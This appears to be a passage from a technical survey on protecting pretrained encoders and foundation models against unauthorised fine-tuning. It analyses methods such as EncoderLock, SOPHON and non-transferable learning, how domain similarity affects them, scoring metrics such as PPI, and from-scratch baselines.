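Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, try to restrict all unauthorised fine-tuning, not just fine-tuning on chosen domains. Early in pretraining, their method selects 70% of the model's weights and trains only those, leaving the rest at their random starting values. The owner then releases all the weights but keeps the selection secret. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both groups, which should disrupt what the model has learned. An authorised user who knows the selection can fine-tune only the selected weights.

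Wang and colleagues tested this method only on language models. After full fine-tuning, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) averaged 68.6% across nine language-task scores without the method and 59.6% with it. This loss is modest and affects harmless tasks as much as harmful ones. The owner needs no prohibited data but has to use the method throughout pretraining, so the method can't protect an encoder that already exists.

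The table compares the methods by the attacker they are designed for and the evidence from their developers.

| Method | What the user may change | Data the owner needs | What the developers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncoderLock | The head only | Authorised images, plus prohibited images with or without labels, or a theme for generating them | Probing on digits and photographs |
| Self-destructing models | The whole model | Labelled examples of the permitted and prohibited tasks | One small experiment with a language model |
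| SOPHON | The whole model | Labelled images from both domains | Five image classifiers and five prohibited datasets, with up to 50 passes of training, plus an image generator |
| LTO | The model's weights, a text prompt or a small added component | A few labelled images per class | Few-shot learning on photographs, with up to 20 images per class in the CLIP tests |
| Secret weight selection | The whole model | Ordinary pretraining data | Two language models |

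## When permitted and prohibited images look alike

A lock should be hardest to build when the permitted and prohibited domains are similar. Features that help a head read house numbers also help it read handwritten digits, so damaging them for one domain should damage them for the other. Ding and colleagues say that EncoderLock works less well on similar domains, but their digit results barely support this when the owner has labels and support it only weakly when the owner has none.

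### Removing a shared direction

A linear example shows the expected trade-off. Suppose that one unit vector in feature space, *u*, separates the authorised classes, and another, *v*, separates the prohibited ones. Let *c* be the cosine of the angle between them. Removing the *v* component from every feature vector turns *u* into *u* − *cv*, which has a squared length of 1 − *c*², so less of *u* is left when the two directions align more closely.

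*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) derives this result and also considers an oblique (tilted) projection. This projection can delete *v* and leave *u* unchanged, but it has to stretch some other vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − *c*²), which can amplify noise.

| Cosine *c* | Squared length of *u* left by plain removal | Minimum stretch for a tilted projection |
|---|---|---|
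| 0.4 | 84% | 1.09 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.40 |
| 0.94 | 12% | 2.93 |
| 1 | 0% | Impossible |

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) built a tilted projection for text features, partly to remove gender while keeping information about a person's profession. They also proved that the tilt makes no difference to a linear head retrained without a penalty on large weights, because the head's predictions depend only on which directions the projection removed. The tilt would therefore protect an owner's existing head, but would not help a customer who trains a new one on authorised images.

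Samanta and colleagues tested feature removal on small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers. In 30 of these networks, features A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions. Removing B's direction reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Training only B's output to stay near zero left A's error unchanged, because the information about B was still in the network. Restoring that output's bias, a single number, raised detection of B from 0.504 to 0.820, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

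Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data, has found a similar pattern. Every unlearning algorithm tested in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) did worse when the data to forget and the data to keep were more entangled in feature space.

Similarity also affects how useful the encoder is before locking. For a two-layer network, *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* predicts that features separate new classes better when those classes resemble the training classes. The exception is when two new classes resemble the same training class, as two models of tank might. The owner may therefore have most reason to lock the domains that are hardest to distinguish from the authorised one.

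### Similar datasets can have different label directions

The cosine *c* compares the directions that separate classes. It differs from the similarity between two datasets, which may depend on background, colour or line thickness.

For example, suppose each image has three features. The authorised 3s and 7s are at (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), and the prohibited ones are at (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). Both datasets have the average vector (10, 0, 0), so the cosine between their averages is 1, but their label directions are perpendicular. Deleting the third feature makes the prohibited 3s and 7s identical and doesn't change the authorised ones.

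Two tasks can also depend on the same feature even when their datasets look different. If the prohibited digits are at (0, 1, 10) and (0, −1, 10), the averages are perpendicular and the datasets look completely different. But the second feature separates the digits in both, so deleting it ruins both tasks.

Ding and colleagues report a dataset cosine of 0.94 between MNIST and EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes, and 0.40 between MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. For these values, 1 − *c*² equals 12% and 84%, but neither figure measures how much of MNIST's class information a lock must destroy.

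### What a lock can raise

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a more general account of when a classifier carries over to a new domain. For a yes-or-no task, and leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of authorised and prohibited images that a head h gets wrong.
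- d(S, T) is a divergence between the two domains. It measures how much more often two heads can disagree on one domain than on the other, and half of it lies between 0 and 1.
- λ is the lowest total error that a single head can reach on the two domains together.

The owner wants to keep ε_S low, which leaves d and λ to raise. Non-transferable learning (NTL) tries to move the domains apart, using its own distance measure. A lock can also raise λ by making it impossible for one head to work well on both domains.

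Suppose the authorised error is 2%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 5%. A head trained on authorised images then gets at most 17% of prohibited images wrong. If a lock raises half the divergence to 100%, the limit becomes 107%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. The head may now fail on prohibited images, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will.

An attacker with labelled prohibited images can train a new head on those alone. For the head that makes the fewest errors on these images, the bound becomes:

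ε_T(new head) ≤ ε_T\* + sampling term

Here ε_T\* is the lowest error that any available head can reach on the prohibited features. The sampling term grows with the complexity of the heads and shrinks as the attacker collects more images. The divergence and λ no longer appear in the bound. In the example, the best head for prohibited images might have a 3% error rate both before and after the domains move apart.

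To withstand a well-trained probe, a lock therefore has to raise ε_T\*. Making the domains more different isn't enough, which is why new heads could undo so much of NTL's protection. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, with values chosen to resemble a set of product reviews, the bound favours ignoring the old domain once an attacker has about 3,130 labelled examples from the new one, however much data the old domain offers.

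Similarity still matters to the owner, because the same features may keep both ε_T\* and ε_S low. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens.

### Similarity and results for twenty digit pairs

Ding and colleagues base their claim partly on the lock with Synthetic Digits authorised and SVHN prohibited, which they call the worst case and attribute to the similarity of the datasets. They measured similarity by running each dataset through VGG-16, a separate pretrained network, and calculating the cosine between the resulting features.

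The table lists these cosines alongside the VGG-11 results. Relative drop and retained skill are calculated from the published accuracies, taking chance accuracy as 10%. The published cosines differ slightly depending on which dataset comes first, and the table uses the row for the authorised dataset.

| Authorised | Prohibited | Cosine | Relative drop, with labels | Retained skill, with labels | Relative drop, without labels | Retained skill, without labels |
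|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | Synthetic Digits | 0.892 | 81% | 9% | 85% | 3% |
| Synthetic Digits | USPS | 0.891 | 80% | 10% | 7% | 92% |
| SVHN | Synthetic Digits | 0.777 | 84% | 7% | 3% | 97% |
| Synthetic Digits | SVHN | 0.768 | 54% | 39% | 17% | 81% |
| USPS | MNIST | 0.712 | 88% | 2% | 54% | 40% |
| Synthetic Digits | MNIST | 0.712 | 79% | 12% | 21% | 77% |
| MNIST | USPS | 0.707 | 91% | −2% | 83% | 8% |
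| MNIST | Synthetic Digits | 0.706 | 80% | 6% | 74% | 13% |
| USPS | SVHN | 0.652 | 71% | 14% | 84% | −1% |
| SVHN | USPS | 0.650 | 83% | 7% | 82% | 9% |
| MNIST-M | Synthetic Digits | 0.606 | 67% | 24% | 35% | 60% |
| Synthetic Digits | MNIST-M | 0.587 | 43% | 50% | 62% | 28% |
| MNIST-M | MNIST | 0.579 | 87% | 3% | 59% | 34% |
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 0.577 | 74% | 14% | 82% | 4% |
| MNIST-M | USPS | 0.570 | 81% | 9% | 68% | 24% |
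| MNIST-M | SVHN | 0.570 | 56% | 32% | 37% | 55% |
| SVHN | MNIST-M | 0.570 | 55% | 36% | 29% | 66% |
| USPS | MNIST-M | 0.551 | 76% | 10% | 79% | 7% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 0.467 | 79% | 11% | 78% | 13% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 0.452 | 57% | 27% | 55% | 28% |

With labels, the claim looks weak. USPS and Synthetic Digits have the highest cosine similarity, yet locking either one against the other gives a relative drop of about 80%. The smallest drop, 43%, is for transfer from Synthetic Digits to MNIST-M, which have a cosine similarity of only 0.59. The case that Ding and colleagues cite did leave the highest accuracy on the prohibited domain, at 41.42%. But when the two datasets swapped roles, the relative drop was 84%. Similarity is practically the same in both directions, so it can't explain that difference.

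Without labels, some similar pairs were very hard to lock. With SVHN authorised, accuracy on Synthetic Digits fell only from 96.96% to 94.01%. The result was similar with ResNet-18, at 88.9%. With Synthetic Digits authorised, accuracy on USPS was still 86.75%, but the reverse lock, with USPS authorised, was one of the strongest, leaving accuracy on Synthetic Digits at 12.66%.

A rank correlation summarises all twenty pairs. It is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if they have opposite orders and near 0 if their orders are unrelated. If similar domains are harder to lock, pairs with a higher cosine should have a smaller relative drop (a negative correlation) and more retained skill (a positive one). Ding and colleagues don't report these correlations, which are calculated here from their figures.

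| Encoder | Lock | Cosine and relative drop | Cosine and retained skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | With labels | +0.35 | −0.33 |
| VGG-11 | Without labels | −0.19 | +0.25 |
| ResNet-18 | With labels | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| ResNet-18 | Without labels | −0.17 | +0.28 |

For VGG-11 with labels, both correlations have the wrong sign for the claim. Without labels, the signs are right for both encoders, but the correlations are weak. With only twenty pairs, values this large would often occur by chance, since a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to pass the usual 5% test. The pairs also aren't independent, because they all come from the same five datasets. Leaving out just the USPS to Synthetic Digits pair would raise the correlation with retained skill for VGG-11 without labels from +0.25 to +0.45.

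The accuracies also vary between experiments. For SVHN to MNIST-M, accuracy under the supervised lock was 32.17% in the main results and 14.6% in the comparison with older methods.

The cosine may also be a poor measure. It puts USPS closer to Synthetic Digits than to MNIST, although USPS and MNIST are both greyscale handwriting. Another measure could order the pairs differently, so these results are stronger evidence against this version of the claim than against the general idea.

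### Difficulty and variety

For VGG-11 with labels, the probe's accuracy before locking predicts the outcome better than the cosine does. Its rank correlation is +0.69 with relative drop and −0.59 with retained skill. The correlation with relative drop arises partly because that measure doesn't correct for chance. Since retained skill does correct for chance, its correlation suggests that the lock did work better on digits that were easy to read. This didn't hold for ResNet-18, where the correlation with retained skill was −0.07.

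Ding and colleagues also suggest that a simple greyscale domain is harder to lock when the authorised domain is complex and colourful. The next table groups the pairs by colour and gives each group's average retained skill.

| Authorised → prohibited | Pairs | VGG-11, with labels | VGG-11, without labels | ResNet-18, with labels | ResNet-18, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey → grey | 2 | 0% | 24% | 4% | 16% |
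| Grey → colour | 6 | 13% | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| Colour → grey | 6 | 9% | 41% | 4% | 15% |
| Colour → colour | 6 | 31% | 65% | 6% | 35% |

Their suggestion fits only one of the four columns, VGG-11 without labels, where locks from colour to grey left 41% of the probe's skill and locks from grey to colour left 9%. When the authorised domain was SVHN, which contains real house numbers, the supervised lock for VGG-11 did change the most weights and lose the most accuracy there, though.

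Pairs of colour datasets were the hardest in three of the four columns. An encoder that must still work on varied, cluttered images has to keep many features, and a new head can use some of them on another varied domain. Similarity alone does not seem to explain the difficulty, because MNIST and USPS are also alike and the supervised lock separated them almost perfectly. Their images are plain enough that an encoder may need few features for either dataset.

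Similar pairs can also be hard to lock without labels because of the contrastive loss. Training has to keep individual SVHN images distinguishable while merging Synthetic Digits images. If the encoder processes both datasets in much the same way, the losses on the two datasets rise and fall together, and their ratio hardly changes. However, the cosine does little to predict when this will happen, since the lock from USPS to Synthetic Digits succeeded.

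### Other tasks and the vision transformer

Locks between different kinds of task give the claim some support. In a VGG-11 network with MNIST authorised, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 1.19%, about chance for 100 classes. Accuracy on EMNIST, which looks much more like MNIST, fell only to 32.04%, compared with chance of about 2%. Ding and colleagues also found that a lock with CIFAR-10 authorised worked less well against CIFAR-100 than against digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both photograph collections, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.97.

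The DINO transformer, locked with ImageNette authorised, behaved differently. The table gives the relative drops, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Prohibited domain | Images | Relative drop, prohibited | Relative drop, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 85.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 77.4% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 51.1% | 0.5% |
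| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 48.3% | 2.4% |

Of the four prohibited domains, MNIST kept the highest accuracy, at 47.56%, although its handwritten digits look nothing like ImageNette's photographs of churches and golf balls. If similarity made locking harder, MNIST should have been the easiest to lock. STL-10, which does contain photographs, fell almost to chance, at 10.53%, while accuracy on ImageNette hardly dropped. CIFAR-10 also contains photographs, and its cosine similarity with STL-10 is 0.83, but its accuracy stayed more than three times as high as STL-10's.

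Digits may be hard to lock on DINO because telling them apart takes only simple features, such as edges and curves, which a photograph encoder can't easily do without. Locking against CIFAR-100 reduced authorised accuracy the most, perhaps because merging 100 classes means suppressing a wider range of features. But these are four single results, so other explanations are possible.

### Harm to admissible domains

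A lock can also lower accuracy on domains the owner never meant to block. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, on the other three digit datasets before and after Ding and colleagues applied the supervised lock to VGG-11.

| Authorised | Prohibited | MNIST | USPS | SVHN | MNIST-M | Synthetic Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | USPS | – | – | 43.7 → 19.6 | 68.2 → 25.3 | 69.6 → 14.5 |
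| MNIST | MNIST-M | – | 96.4 → 69.3 | 43.7 → 19.6 | – | 69.6 → 31.4 |
| USPS | MNIST-M | 97.7 → 81.2 | – | 58.2 → 31.2 | – | 87.1 → 60.9 |
| USPS | Synthetic Digits | 97.7 → 96.8 | – | 58.2 → 45.7 | 65.2 → 57.5 | – |
| SVHN | USPS | 95.3 → 12.0 | – | – | 71.5 → 51.9 | 97.0 → 84.8 |
| SVHN | MNIST-M | 95.3 → 17.3 | 92.7 → 93.1 | – | – | 97.0 → 91.8 |
| MNIST-M | USPS | 98.9 → 98.8 | – | 53.8 → 39.3 | – | 85.9 → 69.1 |
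| Synthetic Digits | MNIST | – | 93.6 → 90.4 | 90.4 → 88.9 | 71.5 → 50.6 | – |
| Synthetic Digits | MNIST-M | 97.1 → 97.2 | 93.6 → 94.2 | 90.4 → 90.2 | – | – |

In the last two rows, the "before" figure for SVHN comes from the main results. The comparison tables give 53.8%, which is the figure for an encoder trained on MNIST-M and appears to be a copying error.

The harm depends heavily on the authorised domain. On the admissible datasets, the probe kept an average of about 33% of its skill when MNIST was authorised and 93% when Synthetic Digits was. The varied colours, positions and backgrounds in Synthetic Digits may force the encoder to preserve features that are useful for other datasets, including the prohibited ones. Attackers retained the most skill when Synthetic Digits was authorised, so an owner who wants a widely useful encoder may have to accept a weaker lock.

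Variety doesn't fully explain the harm, since USPS is as plain as MNIST but the USPS locks did less harm. Some of the harm does follow the resemblance between datasets. With SVHN authorised and MNIST-M prohibited, the lock nearly wiped out accuracy on MNIST, whose digits MNIST-M reuses, but didn't affect accuracy on USPS.

In the military-vehicle experiment, the locks reduced performance most on video-game weapons such as the AK-47, which share the "military" part of the prohibited theme. Ordinary vehicles such as sedans and buses share the "vehicle" part, but performance on them fell about as little as it did on animals, which share neither.

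Heat maps suggest why. On a photograph of a tank, the supervised lock moved the encoder's focus from the gun barrel to the tracks, and the new head misclassified the tank as an armoured support vehicle. Ding and colleagues saw a similar loss of focus on the firing parts of the weapons. If the lock mainly damaged features for barrels, it would hurt the recognition of rifles but leave enough other features to distinguish a bus from a sedan. This explanation is plausible, but a few heat maps can't establish it, and recognition of the weapon images may simply have been easier to disrupt.

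An average over admissible domains could hide this kind of damage. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in unlearning, which often harms mainly the retained images most like the forgotten ones. The paper therefore reports results separately for closely related images and other images.

They also found that restoring accuracy on the related images can partly undo the forgetting. With a standard repair method, accuracy on the forgotten images rose even though their average loss stayed steady. The forgotten images most like the retained ones became recognisable again, while higher losses on the rest kept the average from falling. An owner who tried to restore accuracy on weapons could reopen part of the military domain in the same way.

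### When a lock recognises style

The linear argument at the start treats both domains alike, but a neural network can process images differently according to how they look. Suppose one feature, *d*, is 0 for a 3 and 1 for a 7 in both domains. Another feature, *s*, is 0 for plain authorised images and 1 for colourful prohibited ones. A common network unit outputs max(0, *d* − *s*):

| Image | *d* | *s* | Output |
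|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Authorised 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prohibited 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prohibited 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output separates the authorised digits and merges the prohibited ones, although the same feature distinguishes the digits in both domains. Removing that feature would have ruined both tasks. If the encoder passes on only this output, no new head can recover the prohibited digits.

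When two domains share the same classes, a lock can hardly avoid relying on style, such as colour, texture or background. A handwritten 7 and a 7 on a house have the same label, so only their style shows which one to block. All the digit locks use domains that share classes, as do the dataset groups in NTLBench, the benchmark by Hong and colleagues. Success on these pairs may therefore show that an encoder can tell two styles apart, which is easy for MNIST and SVHN.

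Hong and colleagues found that the older methods struggled on harder datasets, even with their original heads. On Office-Home, an ordinary model averaged 66.4% accuracy on authorised domains and 36.9% on prohibited ones. NTL barely changed either figure (64.8% and 32.4%), while CUPI reduced them to 11.6% and 2.3%, leaving the model useless for both. On digits, all five methods kept at least 95% accuracy on authorised domains and reduced accuracy on prohibited ones to about 12% or less.

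A lock tied to style may also fail when the style changes but the content doesn't. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong et al., 2025) shows that changing the appearance of prohibited images can weaken barriers built by non-transferable learning. Nobody seems to have tested EncoderLock this way. The military-vehicle lock might depend less on style, because its two domains are both photographs but contain different objects.

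## Choosing domain pairs and scoring a lock

The choice of test datasets can determine whether a lock looks strong. When Ding and colleagues locked the DINO transformer, a probe kept 1% of its skill on STL-10 but 41% on CIFAR-10, so testing only on STL-10 would have made the lock look nearly complete. The probe had been about equally accurate on both datasets before locking, and the two share nine of their ten classes.

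The amount of training data may explain part of the gap. EncoderLock's usual test gives the attacker a tenth of the training images, which would be 500 of STL-10's 5,000 and 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000. A CIFAR-10 probe trained on 500 images would show how much this difference matters, but Ding and colleagues don't report one.

### Datasets that overlap

Some pairs of datasets share images or classes, which limits what a lock can do and what its success shows. MNIST-M, which Wang and colleagues used to test non-transferable learning (NTL), reuses MNIST's handwritten digits. If MNIST is authorised and MNIST-M is prohibited, the encoder can distinguish a prohibited 7 from an authorised one only by its background.

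If the roles are swapped, so that MNIST is prohibited and MNIST-M is authorised, the overlap may give an attacker an easy way around the lock. The attacker could blend plain MNIST digits into patches of photographs, turning them into authorised images, which the encoder must still handle. The supervised lock on VGG-11 cut accuracy on MNIST to 12.71%, while accuracy on MNIST-M stayed at about 93%. Blending the digits might recover most of the difference, but Ding and colleagues didn't try this.

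CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share aeroplanes, birds, cars, cats, deer, dogs, horses, ships and trucks. The remaining class is frogs in CIFAR-10 and monkeys in STL-10. To use one head for both datasets, a tester must either drop these two classes, which raises chance accuracy from 10% to 11.1%, or give frogs and monkeys the same label.

A lock between these two datasets also has to rely on how the pictures look. In NTLBench, Hong and colleagues resize every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which enlarges CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pictures and shrinks STL-10's 96 × 96 ones. The CIFAR-10 pictures should then be blurrier, and a model could use the blur to determine which images to misclassify.

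EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, overlaps with MNIST, which affects how to interpret one of EncoderLock's results. EMNIST's 47 classes are the ten digits and 37 classes of letters, and its digits come from the same US government handwriting archive as MNIST's. A lock that authorises MNIST and prohibits EMNIST therefore has to keep digits recognisable in one dataset while making nearly identical digits unrecognisable in the other.

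If all 47 classes are equally common, digits make up 10/47 of the images, or 21.3%. A lock that preserved every digit and destroyed every letter would leave accuracy at 21.3%, plus about two points from guessing at the letters. Ding and colleagues report 32.04% after locking and attribute the weak result to the similarity of the datasets. But if the probe still read every digit, it got only about 14% of the letters right:

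(32.04 − 21.28) / 78.72 = 13.7%

The lock may thus have blocked most of what it could block without harming MNIST. This is uncertain because EMNIST has two versions with 47 classes, and Ding and colleagues don't specify which one they used. In the version with classes of unequal size, digits make up about half the images, so a probe that classified every digit correctly would score about 50% even if it got every letter wrong. A result of 32.04% would then mean that the lock had also reduced accuracy on digits. Separate accuracies for digits and letters would show whether it did.

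### The pairs in published tests

The table lists the domain pairs that researchers used to test the main methods for image classifiers. Each arrow points from the authorised domain to the prohibited one.

| Method or test | Pairs | What they can test | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | Five digit datasets in all 20 directions; CIFAR-10 and STL-10 in both directions; VisDA training set → validation set | Whether a model fails when the style changes and the classes stay the same | Prohibited tasks with new classes |
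| NTLBench | Neighbouring domains in nine groups of datasets | The same question, on more varied images | New classes, and most reverse directions |
| SOPHON | ImageNette → CIFAR-10, CINIC-10, STL-10, MNIST and SVHN | Retraining for a different task | Other authorised domains |
| EncoderLock | Digits in all 20 directions; digits, characters and photographs in several combinations; ImageNette → military vehicles | Changes of style and of task, and harm to admissible domains | A second real dataset for the same theme |
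| Condition-number immunisation | ImageNet → Stanford Cars and Country211; 90 pairs of yes-or-no MNIST tasks | Fine distinctions within a broad authorised domain | The same classes in a different style |
| November 2026 re-test | ImageNet → Stanford Cars, Food-101, Flowers-102 and VMMRdb-196 | Whether protection holds for other training recipes | The effect of similarity between domains |

NTLBench's nine groups allow 116 ordered pairs, but Hong and colleagues pair each domain only with the next one in its group, which gives about 26. They average the results within each group, so a reader can't see which pairs were difficult, or whether reversing a pair would have changed the outcome. The digit results showed that direction matters a great deal for EncoderLock.

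SOPHON succeeded on five datasets, but these cover roughly two tasks. CIFAR-10, STL-10 and CINIC-10, which is an extension of CIFAR-10, largely repeat one task. The "dog" and "truck" classes in these three prohibited datasets also cover ImageNette's spaniels and garbage trucks. MNIST and SVHN add a second task, reading digits.

Zheng and colleagues tested condition-number immunisation on a harder pair, with ImageNet as the permitted domain and Stanford Cars as the prohibited one. ImageNet has classes for several kinds of car, such as convertibles and minivans, so their encoder has to keep some of the features that separate the models in Stanford Cars. This resembles a realistic misuse case, in which the prohibited task is a more specialised version of a permitted one. But ImageNet is so broad that you couldn't tell from a poor result which of its 1,000 classes had interfered with the lock.

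EncoderLock includes one similar test, locking DINO against ImageWoof's dog breeds while keeping ImageNette, which includes spaniels, authorised. Ding and colleagues plot the results but don't list the accuracies.

### Measuring similarity before choosing

To test whether similar domains are harder to lock, a tester must first decide which domains are similar. Several measures of similarity exist, and they can disagree.

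Ding and colleagues measured the similarity between datasets with a feature cosine. Each dataset scores between 0.993 and 0.999 against itself, which suggests that they compared average vectors, since individual images would differ much more. An average doesn't show how a dataset spreads out or where its classes lie. MNIST scores closer to Synthetic Digits (0.71) than to MNIST-M (0.58), even though MNIST-M contains the same handwriting. CIFAR-10 shares nine classes with STL-10 and none with CIFAR-100, yet it scores closer to CIFAR-100 (0.97) than to STL-10 (0.83). The cosine seems to depend more on the format and general look of pictures than on their subject.

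Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance in NTL's training loss, compares whole distributions, so it can distinguish datasets that have the same average but different spreads. But it ignores labels, and its value depends on the width of the kernel. Once two datasets are far apart relative to that width, moving them further apart hardly changes the score, so several distant pairs may score about the same and be hard to rank.

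Another option is to train a classifier to tell which domain an image came from. If its error on new images is *e*, with equal numbers from each domain, the usual distance is:

distance = 2 × (1 − 2*e*)

A classifier that guesses at random has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.25 gives 1, and a perfect classifier gives 2. Most pairs in the lock literature would score close to 2, because a trivial cue is enough to identify the domain. For example, colour alone separates MNIST from SVHN. The measure therefore can't rank such pairs, but it can reveal shortcuts. If a classifier can identify the domain from only the average colour or sharpness of each picture, a lock could use the same cue.

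The optimal-transport dataset distance does take classes into account. It finds the cheapest way to move all the images of one dataset onto those of the other. The cost of matching image *x* to image *x′* is:

cost² = (distance between *x* and *x′*)² + (distance between their classes)²

The distance between two classes is the transport distance between the sets of images with those labels, so the measure works even if one dataset contains digits and the other animals. The result still depends on the features that represent the images. The measure is also symmetric, so it can't explain results that change when the two domains swap roles.

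LogME, short for the logarithm of maximum evidence, estimates how useful an encoder's features are for a labelled task without training a head. It calculates how probable the labels are under a linear model, averaged over the weights the model might have:

evidence = ∫ p(labels | features, *w*) · p(*w*) d*w*

The method chooses the noise level and the spread of the weights *w* that maximise this value, then takes the logarithm. A high score predicts that a linear probe will do well. LogME therefore measures what an attacker could gain from the unlocked encoder. It doesn't involve the authorised domain, so of two prohibited datasets with the same score, one could be much harder to lock than the other. It may also miss classes that only a head with several layers can separate.

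None of these measures shows whether the two tasks rely on the same directions in feature space. In the linear case, that overlap is why a lock reduces performance on the permitted task. A tester could check for it more directly by training a linear head for each domain on the unlocked encoder and measuring the angles between the directions the two heads use. This check needs labels for both domains and covers only linear heads. The published tests of locks don't appear to include it.

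### The Protection Performance Index

Ding and colleagues combine the effects on two domains in one score, the Protection Performance Index (PPI):

PPI = (prohibited accuracy before / after) / (authorised accuracy before / after)

A PPI of 1 means the method reduced both accuracies in the same proportion. The table shows how the score is calculated when MNIST-M is the authorised domain (original accuracy 94.2%) and USPS is the prohibited domain (94.7%).

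| Method | MNIST-M after | USPS after | USPS ratio | MNIST-M ratio | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncoderLock, with labels | 93.5% | 17.8% | 5.32 | 1.01 | 5.28 |
| EncoderLock, without labels | 93.3% | 30.7% | 3.08 | 1.01 | 3.06 |
| NTL | 81.6% | 77.3% | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| CUTI | 66.6% | 90.6% | 1.05 | 1.41 | 0.74 |

CUTI scores below 1 because it did proportionally more harm to the images it was supposed to protect. The formula can also use an admissible domain in place of the authorised one. The supervised lock then scores 5.3 with MNIST, 4.3 with Synthetic Digits and 3.9 with SVHN. The score is lower for SVHN than for MNIST because the lock harmed house numbers more than plain handwriting.

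The index works reasonably well for comparing methods on one pair. It doesn't work for comparing pairs, because each pair has its own ceiling. If the authorised accuracy doesn't change and the probe falls exactly to chance, the score is the starting accuracy multiplied by the number of classes:

highest PPI at chance = accuracy before × number of classes

The next table applies this to four of EncoderLock's results, all with labels. The first three are for DINO and the last is for VGG-11.

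| Authorised → prohibited | Classes | Before | After | PPI | Highest PPI at chance | Retained skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette → STL-10 | 10 | 73.50% | 10.53% | 6.9 | 7.4 | 1% |
| ImageNette → CIFAR-100 | 100 | 53.31% | 12.07% | 4.2 | 53.3 | 21% |
| ImageNette → CIFAR-10 | 10 | 74.99% | 36.70% | 2.0 | 7.5 | 41% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 10 | 43.74% | 18.98% | 2.3 | 4.4 | 27% |

A perfect lock on SVHN would score 4.4, barely more than the partial lock on CIFAR-100. The military-vehicle lock has a PPI of 5.1 with labelled images, almost the same as the lock from MNIST-M to USPS. That similarity means little, especially because the number of military classes is unknown, and so the maximum possible score is too.

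Unequal class sizes can also distort PPI. A head that always predicts 0 gets 17.89% of USPS images right, which would give the lock from MNIST-M a PPI of 5.3, about the same as its actual score. The lock from MNIST to USPS scores 11.4 because its probe's accuracy was 8.47%, the share of USPS images that are 6s. If both heads predicted a single digit for every image, the lock from MNIST would score about twice as high only because its head predicted a rarer digit.

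The score also rises sharply as the protected model's accuracy approaches zero. At one low learning rate, SOPHON's protected model reached 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and the unprotected one reached 74.0%, a ratio of 82. If the protected model had guessed at random, its accuracy would have been about 10% and the ratio only 7.4.

NTLBench instead averages the accuracy on the authorised domain and the error on the prohibited one. This score has no such extremes, but it can rank an unprotected model above locked ones. On DomainNet, a group of six datasets, an unprotected model averages 45.6% accuracy on authorised images and 9.9% on prohibited ones, for a score of 67.9. H-NTL scores 65.6, CUTI 56.0, NTL 53.1 and CUPI 50.3. The unprotected model scores highest because it was already poor at the prohibited domains. A model that failed completely on both domains would still score about 50.

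Retained skill, computed with the share of the most common class as the chance level, avoids most of these problems. Reporting it separately for each domain also keeps a good result on one domain from hiding a bad result on the other. Retained skill still can't show whether an attacker needed the encoder.

### Training from scratch as a security threshold

Ding and colleagues' security test compares a probe on the locked encoder with a model trained from scratch. It also limits accuracy loss on the authorised domain, to 2% in their example. Deng and colleagues compare fine-tuning with training from scratch, and count an attack as a partial success if it beats that baseline but not the unprotected model.

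This baseline shows how much a lock can really take away. After locking, the attacker will choose whichever route works better, so the loss to the attacker is:

loss = accuracy before − the higher of (accuracy after, accuracy from scratch)

A lock on an easy digit task denies an attacker very little, because the attacker can train a model from scratch instead. On MNIST, SOPHON cut accuracy after fine-tuning from 99.0% to 11.8%, a relative drop of 88%. But a model trained from scratch reached 98.4%, so the attacker lost only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the relative drop was slightly smaller, at 83%, but the attacker lost 22.2 points because training from scratch reached only 62.7%. The losses were 25.4 points on STL-10 and 8.4 on SVHN. Digit datasets are still convenient for studying how locks work.

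The three pairs of digit datasets that passed Ding and colleagues' security test also had some of the strongest locks in the main results, all with prohibited accuracy below 18%. Prohibited accuracy was 41.42% for the supervised lock from Synthetic Digits to SVHN and 94.01% for the unlabelled lock from SVHN to Synthetic Digits. The first might still pass the test, since house numbers are fairly easy to learn from scratch. The second is much more likely to fail, but confirming either result would require a baseline.

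Some locks would fail because they reduce accuracy on authorised images too much. With VGG-11, the supervised locks reduced authorised accuracy by an average of 3.0 percentage points when USPS was authorised and 3.5 when SVHN was, so at least one lock in each group must have exceeded the 2% limit.

The threshold also depends on how much data the attacker has. A baseline model trained from scratch needs many more images than a probe, so the threshold is low when data is scarce. The tester should therefore train both models on the same images and tune them with equal care. A poorly trained probe makes the lock look more secure than it is, and a poorly trained baseline has the opposite effect.

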